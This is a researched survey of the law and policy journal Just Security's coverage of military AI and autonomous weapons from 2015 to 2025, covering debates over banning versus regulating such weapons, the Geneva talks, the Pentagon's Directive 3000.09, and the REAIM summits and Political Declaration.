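# Just Security's coverage of military AI and autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2025

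## What is Just Security, and how much has it published on military AI?

Just Security is an online law and policy journal that New York University's law school hosts at its Reiss Center on Law and Security. It covers national security, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at NYU, and Steve Vladeck, then at American University, started it as a blog on September 23, 2013. Goodman still edits it, now with Tess Bridgeman, and its contributors include law professors, former government lawyers, military officers and human rights advocates. Between 2015 and 2025, the journal published about 30 articles on autonomous weapons and other military uses of artificial intelligence, and roughly 100 more on AI in other settings, from border surveillance to chip exports.

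### Editors, authors and formats

The site began in the later years of the "war on terror", and its first subjects were drone strikes, surveillance and detention. NYU Law's *New blog Just Security to launch, led by Ryan Goodman* lists officials, legislators, foreign policy experts and journalists as the intended audience. The site's welcome post promised quick reactions to events, longer analysis and structured debates, beginning with one on the National Security Agency's collection of telephone metadata.

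Granick (2013) explained in *Just Security Blog Launch* that the site's own board would at first write most of the content, alongside guest posts and letters. Outsiders can now submit articles as well. Under the contributor guidelines, last updated in October 2024, submissions should be complete drafts, usually of 1,200 to 2,500 words, with links instead of footnotes. Authors must disclose any part they have played in the matter they write about. Most of the articles on weapons are therefore short arguments or explainers by people who work on the subject, some of them for organizations with a declared stance on it. The editors take no collective position, and according to Just Security's *About Us* page, the views in an article belong to its author alone. The page also acknowledges support from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Open Society Foundations, Atlantic Philanthropies, NYU and individual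 donors.

The site has moved once within NYU. ABA Journal's *Just Security* entry places it at the law school's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. Orey, the law school's public affairs director, writes in the 2022 profile *Broadening the Conversation* that it has been at the Reiss Center since 2018. In 2020, Bridgeman took over from Vladeck, who stayed on as an executive editor. Both current editors-in-chief have worked as national security lawyers in government, Bridgeman as deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council and Goodman as an adviser to the Defense Department's general counsel, a job for which he left the site for a year in 2015. Orey writes that in 2022 two full-time editors worked under them, along with a larger part-time group that included 21 students from NYU and Yale.

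Just Security has published on AI in most of its formats. In October 2023, Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow there, introduced a symposium on AI governance, a set of commissioned essays on that theme. The podcast has included interviews on AI regulation and military AI summits. For larger government announcements, the editors have gathered short comments from several experts on one page, as they did for the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. They also occasionally publish official texts, such as a May 2019 speech on the law of war by Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel. The speech matters as a statement of the American government's position rather than as commentary.

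### Its relation to Lawfare

Readers often pair Just Security with Lawfare, a Washington site on the same field of law. Robert Chesney, Jack Goldsmith and Benjamin Wittes founded Lawfare three years before Just Security began (Wittes, 2010, *Welcome to Lawfare*). Wittes welcomed the new site and interviewed its two editors in *Lawfare Podcast Episode #42* (2013). Vladeck, who already wrote for Lawfare, told its readers in *Lawfare and Just Security* (2013) that he planned to continue.

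Just Security is more liberal than Lawfare, but people have disputed how much more since it launched. *Welcome to the Blogosphere, Just Security!* (2013), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the new site the progressive counterpart to a "very conservative" Lawfare. A reader replied that Lawfare was centrist, at least for Washington. Vladeck and a co-author responded on Just Security in March 2017, after an article in the *New York Times Magazine* had drawn a similar contrast. They accepted that their own contributors were "generally more liberal" and less inclined to trust the executive branch. But they rejected the label "lefty Lawfare", arguing that neither site selected articles to fit its editors' opinions, and instead compared the two sites to a "two-newspaper town".

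Vladeck was then the only person on the mastheads of both Just Security and Lawfare, and his double role is the closest link between them. The Lawfare Institute publishes Lawfare in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, and Lawfare's *Masthead* lists a separate staff under Wittes. The two sites are friendly competitors without a common owner, so it would be wrong to call them "sister sites".

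### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The drones that dominated the site's early coverage mostly don't fit this definition, because a remote crew flies them and decides what to hit. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell writes that an autonomous weapon can attack something nobody had identified when it was launched, and she treats AI as the distinctive feature of such weapons. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, uses a broader definition that includes land mines, which act on a simple trigger. How much a ban would cover depends heavily on which of these definitions its drafters adopt, which is one reason the diplomacy has been slow.

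A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people, who then formally make the decision. The Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender reportedly work this way. Because a person approves the strike, however quickly, the software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Rules written only for autonomous weapons would not cover it.

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers and some uses of land mines. It had 117 states parties when the talks opened in Geneva in 2014. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others would accept. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal expert meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties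 then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 and has met every year since. Diplomats in these talks call the weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS.

The consensus rule has shaped what the group can produce. In 2018 its members were considering four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no new measures. They were still divided over much the same options in 2021, when they failed to agree on any conclusions. They could agree on more general points. The guiding principles that the treaty's parties endorsed in 2019 affirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions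 in attack. The group's mandate for 2024 and 2025 was to draft, again by consensus, elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether that meant a treaty. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited using systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

That wording comes from "meaningful human control", a standard that the British group Article 36 proposed in 2013. Under this standard, people must keep real control over the use of force, and pressing a button without understanding what will follow does not count. Its supporters differ over how much control is enough. For example, a commander might launch a weapon that searches an area for two hours and destroys any enemy radar it detects. On a loose reading, the commander has kept control by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target. A strict reading would require somebody to check each radar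 before the strike, or at least to be able to call the strike off.

The United States used different wording in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from November 2012, before the Geneva talks began. The directive required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not define "appropriate". It did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. It required realistic testing, and a weapon that could not finish an engagement as its operators intended had to stop or ask for further human input. Senior officials also had to approve most autonomous weapons designed to apply lethal force, once before development and again before fielding. The main exceptions were human-supervised weapons that defended bases and vehicles against sudden mass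 attack and did not select people as targets. The department kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it revised the directive in January 2023.

### Counting the articles

Two lists on Just Security's site give a rough measure of its coverage. The page for the tag *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* held 32 items in April 2025. The site also keeps a catalogue of its AI articles. According to the catalogue's introduction, the site's work on AI began in 2020, so the catalogue omits everything earlier. In November 2026 it had 111 entries for 2020 to 2025, once two misprinted dates are corrected (a podcast on the Paris summit of February 2025 is listed under 2024, and another article under 224).

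| Year | Weapons tag | AI catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | – |
| 2016 | 5 | – |
| 2017 | 3 | – |
| 2018 | 0 | – |
| 2019 | 2 | – |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 12 |
| 2022 | 1 | 5 |
| 2023 | 9 | 23 |
| 2024 | 4 | 32 |
| 2025 | 1 (to April) | 38 |
| Total | 32 | 111 |

The two lists share twelve articles and together contain 131 separate items, one of which is the catalogue page itself. Judged by their titles, 13 of the catalogue's 111 entries concern weapons or armed conflict. The figure of about 30 includes these 13, three weapons articles that the catalogue omits, and the 14 tagged items from before 2020.

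By this count, the site's output on military AI hardly grew. It averaged just under three articles a year in both 2015–2019 and 2020–2025, with a peak of seven in 2023. Nearly all the growth in the catalogue came from other subjects. Of the 38 entries for 2025, only Lena Trabucco's "Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons" is plainly about weapons.

Some of the yearly figures reflect a single project or event. Five of the 12 catalogue entries for 2021 belong to one series, by Corin Stone, on AI in the American intelligence agencies. Fifteen of the 23 for 2023 appeared in the last three months of that year, when the symposium ran and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The early weapons articles tend to cluster around meetings in Geneva, namely the CCW meetings of April and December 2016 and the first GGE session in November 2017. Yet the tag has nothing for 2018,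 when the GGE met twice and drew up most of its guiding principles. The editors may have been focused on other subjects. Just Security's *More or Less Justice?*, a look back after six years, describes authors and readers as newly preoccupied with election interference, disinformation and whether the American government was obeying the law.

Neither list is an exact record of the coverage. The weapons tag includes a weekly roundup of United Nations news and an article on the doctrine of manifestly unlawful orders in Israel, but not Rosen's "Unhuman Killings: AI and Civilian Harm in Gaza" or Arthur Holland Michel's "The Machine Got it Wrong?", which both directly concern military AI. Only the second of Andrea Farrés Jiménez's two articles on gender and the law of war has the tag. The catalogue omits "An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons" from 2020 and two articles from the spring of 2023,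 one on the first international summit on responsible military AI and one on the cluster munitions treaty as a model for autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* category page also showed 111 articles in December 2025, but the matching total is a coincidence, because the category includes pieces that the catalogue does not.

The tag has also changed since April 2025, and by June 2026 its page on Just Security listed 56 articles. Much of the increase probably came from a site redesign in which the staff reworked the tags, which Just Security's *A Mission-Driven Makeover* describes. Some of the additions are doubtful, such as a report on a court case about secret drone memos. Others fill a gap, since a 53-article version of the list includes a report from the opening day of the first Geneva expert meeting, in 2014. The site was therefore covering autonomous weapons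 before 2015, and 30 is better read as a minimum than as a total.

Even if that figure were doubled, it would be a small share of what the site has published. Just Security's *Recent Articles* page listed 13,904 items in November 2026, including daily news roundups. The whole AI catalogue, including 76 entries for 2026, has 187 entries, a little over 1 percent of that total.

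## Did its authors think autonomous weapons should be banned, 2015 to 2022?

Most authors who took a position preferred regulation to a ban, or thought the existing law of war was sufficient. But an article in May 2015 called for a comprehensive ban, and in 2021 two authors from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested ruling out weapons that target people. About half of the 16 or so people who wrote the main articles between 2014 and 2022 had worked for a military or a defense ministry, which may partly explain the range of views.

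### What counts as human control?

Sarah Knuckey, a human rights lawyer, reported on the first Geneva meeting in *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons* (May 2014). She picked out four issues: the broad agreement to keep talking, the weight that states gave to ethics and politics, "meaningful human control" as a possible guiding principle, and legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Two years later, another Just Security article credited Knuckey with a different list, which included human control and weapons reviews but replaced her other two issues with definitions and accountability.

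Of the four, governments disagreed most about human control. Germany told the 2014 meeting that an "emerging consensus" supported it. The United States doubted that it could serve as the main guideline, and Pakistan thought it too weak unless its supporters also backed a ban.

A reply to Knuckey, *Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2014), came from an author whose disclaimer mentions the Australian Department of Defence. The author imagines a weapon that has no meaningful human control but distinguishes civilians from fighters better than a human-controlled one. The author argues that calling this weapon unlawful lets an unwritten requirement of control override the written duty to minimize civilian harm. On this view, control is a means of protecting civilians, and a commander could drop it if something else protected them better. The hypothetical helps show where people disagree, but it assumes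 a level of performance that opponents of these weapons doubt.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to give the phrase a usable meaning in *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons* (March 2015). They were working on a project at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had earlier played a leading role in the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's author page for Paul Scharre. They found that supporters of meaningful human control had three worries: that nobody would be accountable for what the weapons did, that people would shift the moral responsibility for killing onto machines, and that the weapons might run out of control. In answer they proposed three components:

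- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give people effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre's main example is a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile. They count this as meaningful human control, because a definition that excluded it would also exclude many weapons that armed forces have used for decades without controversy. The example shows that control cannot depend on seeing the target, but the pilot still picks a particular aircraft, while somebody who sends a weapon to search an area for radars does not pick a particular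 radar. The three components leave open whether knowing enough about the area can make up for not choosing the specific target. Horowitz and Scharre call the components a starting point, and do not say whether human control is a new legal principle or just a way of complying with existing ones.

### The case for a ban

*US Needs to Stop Tiptoeing Around the "Killer Robots" Threat* (May 2015) presents the case of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations. It followed the second Geneva meeting, where only the United States and Israel wanted to keep open the option of acquiring autonomous weapons. Canada, France and Britain said they would not pursue them but did not support a ban. They backed calls for more transparency and for sharing good practice in national weapons reviews. The author considers this inadequate because each government would be policing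 itself, and wants a treaty that prohibits any system outside human control before armies field it.

The article's main precedent is American policy on landmines. President Clinton called early for the "eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines, but the United States then stayed out of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and the Obama administration made joining it an objective only in 2014. The author warns that this could happen again, with other countries writing the rules while Washington holds back. This is a reasonable political forecast but a weaker argument for acting early, because landmines had already injured large numbers of civilians when governments banned them, while campaigners against autonomous weapons were asking states to act on a prediction.

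### The case against singling out a technology

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general, had drawn the opposite lesson from landmines shortly before that meeting. In *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, he argues that a ban is based on a technology as it exists at one moment, and stays in force after the facts change. The mine treaty, for example, prohibits even newer mines that disable themselves after a set time. An air force could scatter these on an enemy airfield and leave the runway intact for relief flights after the war. Without them, it may have to blow up the runway.

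In Dunlap's grimmest example, from the 1991 Gulf War, American forces could not use tear gas to drive Iraqi soldiers from their trenches because armies may not use it in combat. Instead, they fitted tanks with plows and buried some of the soldiers alive, which was lawful. Dunlap wanted lawyers to regulate a weapon's effects and insist on "strict compliance" with the general principles of the law of war. He thought emotion was driving the campaign against autonomous weapons, as it had driven earlier campaigns against other weapons. His cases show that a ban can lead armies to do something worse, but not that autonomous weapons would do less harm than the alternatives. That depends on how well the weapons work.

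*Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might be Smarter Than Banning Them* (August 2015) is the fullest legal argument against a ban. One of the site's editors wrote it, probably Michael Schmitt, a former military lawyer. Dunlap had praised Schmitt's earlier criticism of Human Rights Watch. The article responded to an open letter in which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The editor found the letter "viscerally appealing" but thought its supporters had misunderstood the law.

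The editor starts from the claim that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. The law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a weapon is prohibited depends on its sensors, its munition and where people use it. A system that attacked any human in a city would be illegal, but one that attacked warships with no civilian vessels nearby would not. This is a persuasive reading of the rules on weapons, and other authors on the site repeated it, but not everyone accepts that it settles the matter. Austria told the 2014 meeting that weapons without meaningful human control already violate humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) bases its objections on human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as war and so also covers police use.

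The editor also argues that the law can require a commander to use an autonomous weapon. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, including in their choice of weapon, so the editor concludes that a commander must choose an autonomous weapon if one is available and would spare civilians. This follows from the rule, but the editor writes that a commander also may not use an autonomous weapon when another feasible weapon would do less harm for a similar military advantage. The commander's duty therefore depends on which weapon would perform better in a given attack. The editor expects autonomous weapons to outperform people "often" at identifying targets, but offers no test results. Until there are some, the argument establishes only that a total ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

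The editor's main concession concerns proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage can change within hours. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy military trucks near a bridge that an enemy column is about to cross. Destroying the trucks matters a great deal, and the law might tolerate some risk to people living nearby. If the column surrenders an hour later, the same strike achieves almost nothing and the same risk becomes excessive, but the weapon is still following the earlier judgment. That judgment becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon ranges, unless its programming restricts it to attacks with little or no civilian harm. This claim has held up best of the three, and it is a good reason to limit how long and how widely such weapons may search.

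The editor proposed limits of roughly that kind. States could require that commanders be able to recall a weapon, narrow what it may attack, restrict what it can learn after launch, or keep it out of cities. The CCW already has similar rules on how long some mines stay active and on incendiary weapons near civilians. The editor doubted that "the States that matter" would sign a ban, but did not rule out a later one and admitted that waiting too long was a risk.

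The two sides were therefore closer than the words "ban" and "regulate" suggest. The open letter would have allowed weapons under meaningful human control, and the editor's rules were meant to keep weapons under that control. The two sides disagreed more about timing and about whether a treaty is worth having without the main military powers.

### Which bans have lasted?

Scharre answered Dunlap by name in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Policy-Making Amid Disruptive Technological Change*, published during the first GGE session in November 2017. He agreed that technical restrictions become outdated. In 1868, states banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams without foreseeing tracer rounds and small grenades, which armies now use despite the rule. The 1907 rules on poison gas covered only projectiles, so Germany released gas from canisters at Ypres in 1915 and defended the attack on that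 ground. The bans on biological weapons (1972), on using the environment as a weapon (1976) and on blinding lasers (1995) have lasted better. Scharre suggests this is because they target a weapon's purpose. The laser ban, for example, covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever their power.

But Scharre rejected Dunlap's conclusion that states should stop singling out technologies. He considered some weapons worse than others, and thought the general principles of the law of war had failed to prevent the worst horrors of past wars. He argued that restraint lasts when a weapon's horror outweighs its usefulness, when each side fears retaliation, and when the line between permitted and forbidden acts is clear. The European powers did not use poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, where any use would have crossed the line. Their restraint on bombing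 cities collapsed because they were still allowed to bomb military targets inside them. German crews hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler answered with the Blitz.

Scharre's own cases fit the rule about intended use only loosely. The 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities also concerned use rather than technology, and it failed. The ban on expanding bullets named a specific technology and has mostly held. The condition about clear lines explains more of the record, but a ban on autonomous weapons would have trouble meeting it because nobody had agreed on where human control begins or ends. Scharre responded by asking which decisions in war people would want to keep for themselves even if machines could do everything. He found it hard to see how killing "unchecked by human hands" would benefit humanity, but did not endorse the campaign's treaty.

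Part of his reason was the speed of AI research. In *The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Governmental Meeting*, the first half of the same article, he notes that diplomats had not met for 18 months. During that time, DeepMind had built a version of its Go program that taught itself the game and beat the 2016 version 100 games to zero. He also describes the AI of 2017 as "brittle", meaning it could fail suddenly when conditions changed and be fooled by false data. A treaty based on the abilities or weaknesses of that year's systems would soon have been out of date.

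### Reports from the talks

Two lawyers with military backgrounds did much of the reporting from Geneva. Chris Ford, of the US Naval War College, and Chris Jenks, a law professor, attended the April 2016 meeting and wrote *The International Discussion Continues* (2016). Jenks had spent more than 20 years in the Army and later advised the Pentagon's general counsel in 2017 and 2018, according to his Just Security author page.

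They found that delegates argued more about whether to define autonomy than about how to define it. Some campaign groups opposed trying because they expected it to slow everything down. Most states liked "meaningful human control", the Americans preferred their own "appropriate human judgment", and the British proposed an "intelligent partnership" between people and computers. The meeting's recommendation used "appropriate human involvement" instead. Most governments that spoke about national weapons reviews supported them, but China doubted that they were sufficient and India questioned their value. A Russian delegate warned that his country might withdraw from the consensus if the planned GGE became more than a place for discussion.

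*What to Expect from Next Week’s Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) reports that the treaty was also about $163,000 short of funds that November and that 54 states owed contributions, from $2.69 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo to $194,287.44 for Brazil.

The conference created the GGE anyway. *CCW Review Conference* (2016), probably by Jenks, explains that the group could "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" but had no mandate to negotiate. Even this passed only because Russia abstained. Of the treaty's 121 members, 16 supported a ban, and 12 of those were in Central or South America.

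The author blames the low number partly on the campaign's focus on "fully autonomous" weapons, which did not exist. If autonomy means selecting and attacking targets, about 30 countries had made or used such weapons since 1980, and their governments were unlikely to outlaw what they already owned. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also notes that the usual definition covers mundane systems that are decades old. The article that gives the figure of 30 does not break it down by type, and the count may include ship defenses against incoming missiles, which the editor who opposed a ban in 2015 had described as outside the debate.

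The article also predicted that the GGE would get more meetings in 2018 rather than a negotiating mandate, which is what happened. It raised the question of when supporters of a ban would look outside the CCW, as governments had done for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and suggested that a "Mexico City or Rio" convention might follow. By late 2021, most states at the GGE wanted a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), although a binding instrument need not be a full ban. States moved outside the CCW in 2023, when 152 of them voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, as *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* recounts. The resolution called for governments' views and did not start treaty negotiations. The forecast was right about the pressure to go elsewhere,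 but states added a second forum without leaving the CCW, for which Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* lists two GGE sessions and a review conference in 2026.

### Who decides to kill?

Other authors thought the debate relied on the wrong comparison. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, argues in *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal* (September 2016) that people on both sides switch between treating an autonomous weapon as a weapon and treating it as a soldier. It is lawful as a weapon if people can use it against military targets only, but it fails the standard for a soldier because it cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian by itself. Supporters of a ban hold it to the soldier's standard but want to prohibit it under a weapons treaty, while skeptics of a ban apply weapons law and then claim that it may behave more humanely than a soldier.

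Crootof thought child soldiers and animals were closer comparisons for autonomous weapons, since both can act unpredictably and neither can be held responsible for a war crime. But the rules on child soldiers exist to protect the children, and there is hardly any law on animals in combat. She wanted a new treaty, negotiated outside the CCW, that could also cover drone swarms and autonomous malware. Her *Limits of Analogy* (2018) reaches the same conclusion at greater length. The new law she wanted could either regulate autonomous weapons or ban them.

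*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill* (September 2017) draws on research at the Naval War College. The author imagines an unmanned submarine authorized to attack hostile warships after months without human contact, during which it has taught itself to identify them better. The author thinks even this machine decides nothing, because people gave it the goal and the freedom to pursue it. The legal test is whether those people can reasonably predict what kind of target it will attack. If they can't, they have given up their duty to decide who dies, and the weapon is unlawful. A weapon that keeps learning at sea could fail this test. The test does not require a person to approve each attack, and the author warns that requiring approval could lose a battle against a fast-moving swarm.

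### The quieter years

The GGE met in April and August 2018, according to Digital Watch, during the gap in articles under the weapons tag that followed Scharre's two-part article. Lawfare reported on the group that year.

Ney (2019), the Pentagon's general counsel, argued in *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces’ Third International Conference* that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself", much as the Australian author had in 2014. He pointed to a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, which no human gunner could do manually. He also warned against rules that "stigmatize" new technology. The example is a strong one for defense against projectiles, but it has little bearing on weapons that hunt for people. Lawfare published the same speech that day in *Defense Department General Counsel Remarks at IDF Conference* (Jurecic 2019). Within the week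 Just Security ran a sharp reply, *A Critique of Defense Dept General Counsel Ney’s Remarks*, which addressed civilian deaths and urban warfare but not the passage on autonomous weapons.

By September 2020 governments' positions had hardened. *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons* (2020), probably by the legal scholar Dustin Lewis, describes three camps. The United States, Russia and a few others, including Australia and Israel, thought existing law was mostly sufficient and claimed that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. Dozens of states wanted new law, with Austria, Brazil and Chile calling for negotiations. A middle group wanted more detailed talks and feared that impatient governments would start a rival process. Russia stayed away from that month's session without any public explanation, and the Chilean delegate said it needed to be in the room.

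Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) describes the same session as one of "growing convergence" on what a treaty should contain. The two accounts are compatible. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, focused on how many delegations agreed, while the Just Security author focused on the holdouts' ability to block them under the consensus rule.

Neil Davison and Jonathan Horowitz of the ICRC came closer to supporting a ban than anyone on the site had since 2015. Their *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict* (March 2021) responds to a US commission on AI and national security, which had opposed a treaty because states lacked an agreed definition, could not easily verify compliance and expected adversaries to cheat. Davison and Horowitz argued that any autonomous weapon is unpredictable, because its user does not know exactly whom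 or what it will strike, or when. They thought machine learning makes this worse, because even the developers may be unable to explain how the system picks its targets. The Naval War College author had been satisfied if people could predict the class of target, but Davison and Horowitz wanted limits on the types of weapon and the situations in which armies use them, human supervision with an off switch, and possibly the exclusion of weapons that target people directly. They left open whether these limits should be new law, policy standards or best practices.

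The last article of the period does not discuss a ban. In *Gendering the Legal Review of New Means and Methods of Warfare* (August 2022), part of a series that the ICRC hosted with Just Security, Andrea Farrés Jiménez asks what governments should check when they review AI-enabled weapons. Her main example is the "signature strike", in which American drone crews attacked people based on their behavior. Being a man of military age in certain regions reportedly counted toward being targeted. If analysts then record the dead as combatants and developers train software on those records, the software will learn the same assumption. She had made a related point in *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law*, using figures from Syria for 2011 to 2016, when shelling and bombing caused 75 percent of violent deaths among civilian women but 49 percent among civilian men. These figures concern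 conventional weapons, so they are not evidence of bias in AI, but they do show that the choice of weapon affects which civilians die. She wants reviewers to collect data by sex and bring in gender specialists before a system reaches the field.

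## How did it cover new rules for military AI and the targeting systems used in Gaza, 2023 to 2025?

Just Security covered the new rules mainly by following a series of international summits, and in 2023 it also published two arguments for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its two main articles on Gaza were about decision-support systems, which such a treaty would probably not cover.

### The Pentagon's revised directive

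The US Defense Department reissued Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, on January 25, 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the two rounds of senior approval. Most of the changes add detail. A weapon must now stay within the geographic area its commander intended, as well as the time limit. Officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Any AI in a weapon must meet the department's five ethical principles, adopted in 2020, one of which requires that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

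Human Rights Watch objected to some of the rewording. The 2012 text defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. The new definition covers only force used against such people or objects. On the group's reading, a strike that hits the right target but also wrecks civilian infrastructure no longer counts as a failure to be avoided. A department official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The department also deleted several uses of "control", which the official said had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The new text still does not define "appropriate", and senior officials can still waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

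Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, agreed that the directive's substance had hardly changed but thought the extra clarity was worth having. She wrote that outsiders had mistaken the 2012 directive for a moratorium, while some officials inside the department had treated it as a barrier to development. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and Kahn saw no evidence that this had changed. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the review has ever stopped or altered a weapon.

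Kahn's analysis appeared in Lawfare. Emmons had reported the revision there two days after it took effect, in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* (2023). Just Security seems to have run no article devoted to the revision. Its weapons tag listed none in April 2025, and its AI catalogue lists none either, although the catalogue has gaps that spring and may have missed one. Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 version, annotated the new text for his think tank in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

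### The summits and the Political Declaration

*Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (March 2023), by Vestner and François-Blouin of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, does mention the revision in passing. It covers the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organized in The Hague that February. About 2,000 people attended. Afterwards 57 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action that committed them to little more than further dialogue and sharing good practice. India, Brazil and South Africa took part but did not endorse it, and the organizers had not invited Russia.

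Vestner and François-Blouin thought the summit mattered because it covered all military AI, including its nuclear risks, while the CCW talks in Geneva dealt only with autonomous weapons. They acknowledged that Western governments and institutions were driving the process. They also reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether an approach based on "responsible AI" could prevent unethical uses.

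At the summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. The final text of November 2023, available as AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), contains ten measures. Under these, governments should review whether their military AI complies with international law, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their working lives and be able to shut them down. They should also train staff to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. The final measures replaced the February draft's call for appropriate levels of human judgment with the even vaguer "appropriate care".

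The declaration covers any military use of AI, whereas the Pentagon's directive excludes systems that are not weapons and so probably does not apply to a program that only draws up lists of targets. But the declaration is not binding, and the governments whose conduct most worried its supporters did not endorse it. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), 32 states had endorsed it by November 1, 2023. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, but China, Russia and Israel had not.

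That figure of 54 comes from Just Security's *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, in which Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury previewed the Seoul summit of September 2024. They reported that 35 countries, including China, had already negotiated and agreed on its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. At the summit, 61 countries endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. In Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026), Vestner and Cleobury explain that China objected mainly to language about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

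Their other forecast, that the UN General Assembly would play a larger role, held up better. The summit's hosts brought a resolution on military AI to the Assembly that autumn, and the United States supported it. In October 2025, under President Trump, the United States voted against the follow-up resolution. By then, work on the Political Declaration had also stopped. The declaration was voluntary and depended heavily on US sponsorship, which ended within two years of the final text.

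Brianna Rosen gave a blunter account of the Seoul summit in Just Security's podcast *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), recorded before she flew home. She called the Blueprint's principles "quite banal" and was disappointed that about 30 governments would not endorse even those. She did not think the refusals showed indifference, because Chinese delegates had privately told her session that Israel's use of AI in Gaza concerned them.

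Rosen thought governments had focused too much on autonomous weapons and too little on how AI might affect decisions to go to war. She imagined a government using software to predict an invasion, attacking months before it was due, and describing the prediction simply as intelligence. A Just Security article from October 2023, probably by Gavin Wilde, had raised a related risk, citing research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of an accident, such as shooting down an aircraft, when a machine directed the attack. Both risks are hypothetical, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not address either of them.

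### The case for a treaty

In March 2023, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch argued that the voluntary American and Dutch documents from The Hague might encourage more investment in autonomous weapons, because they accepted the development of these weapons as long as it followed existing law. Their article, which Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic republished as *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, compared the two documents with the Belén Communiqué. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states had adopted the communiqué in Costa Rica a week after the summit. It called for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations.

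They wanted the treaty to prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people. All other weapons with some autonomy would have to remain under meaningful human control. This is more specific than most of what campaigners proposed on the site in 2015, and it would leave many existing missile defenses lawful.

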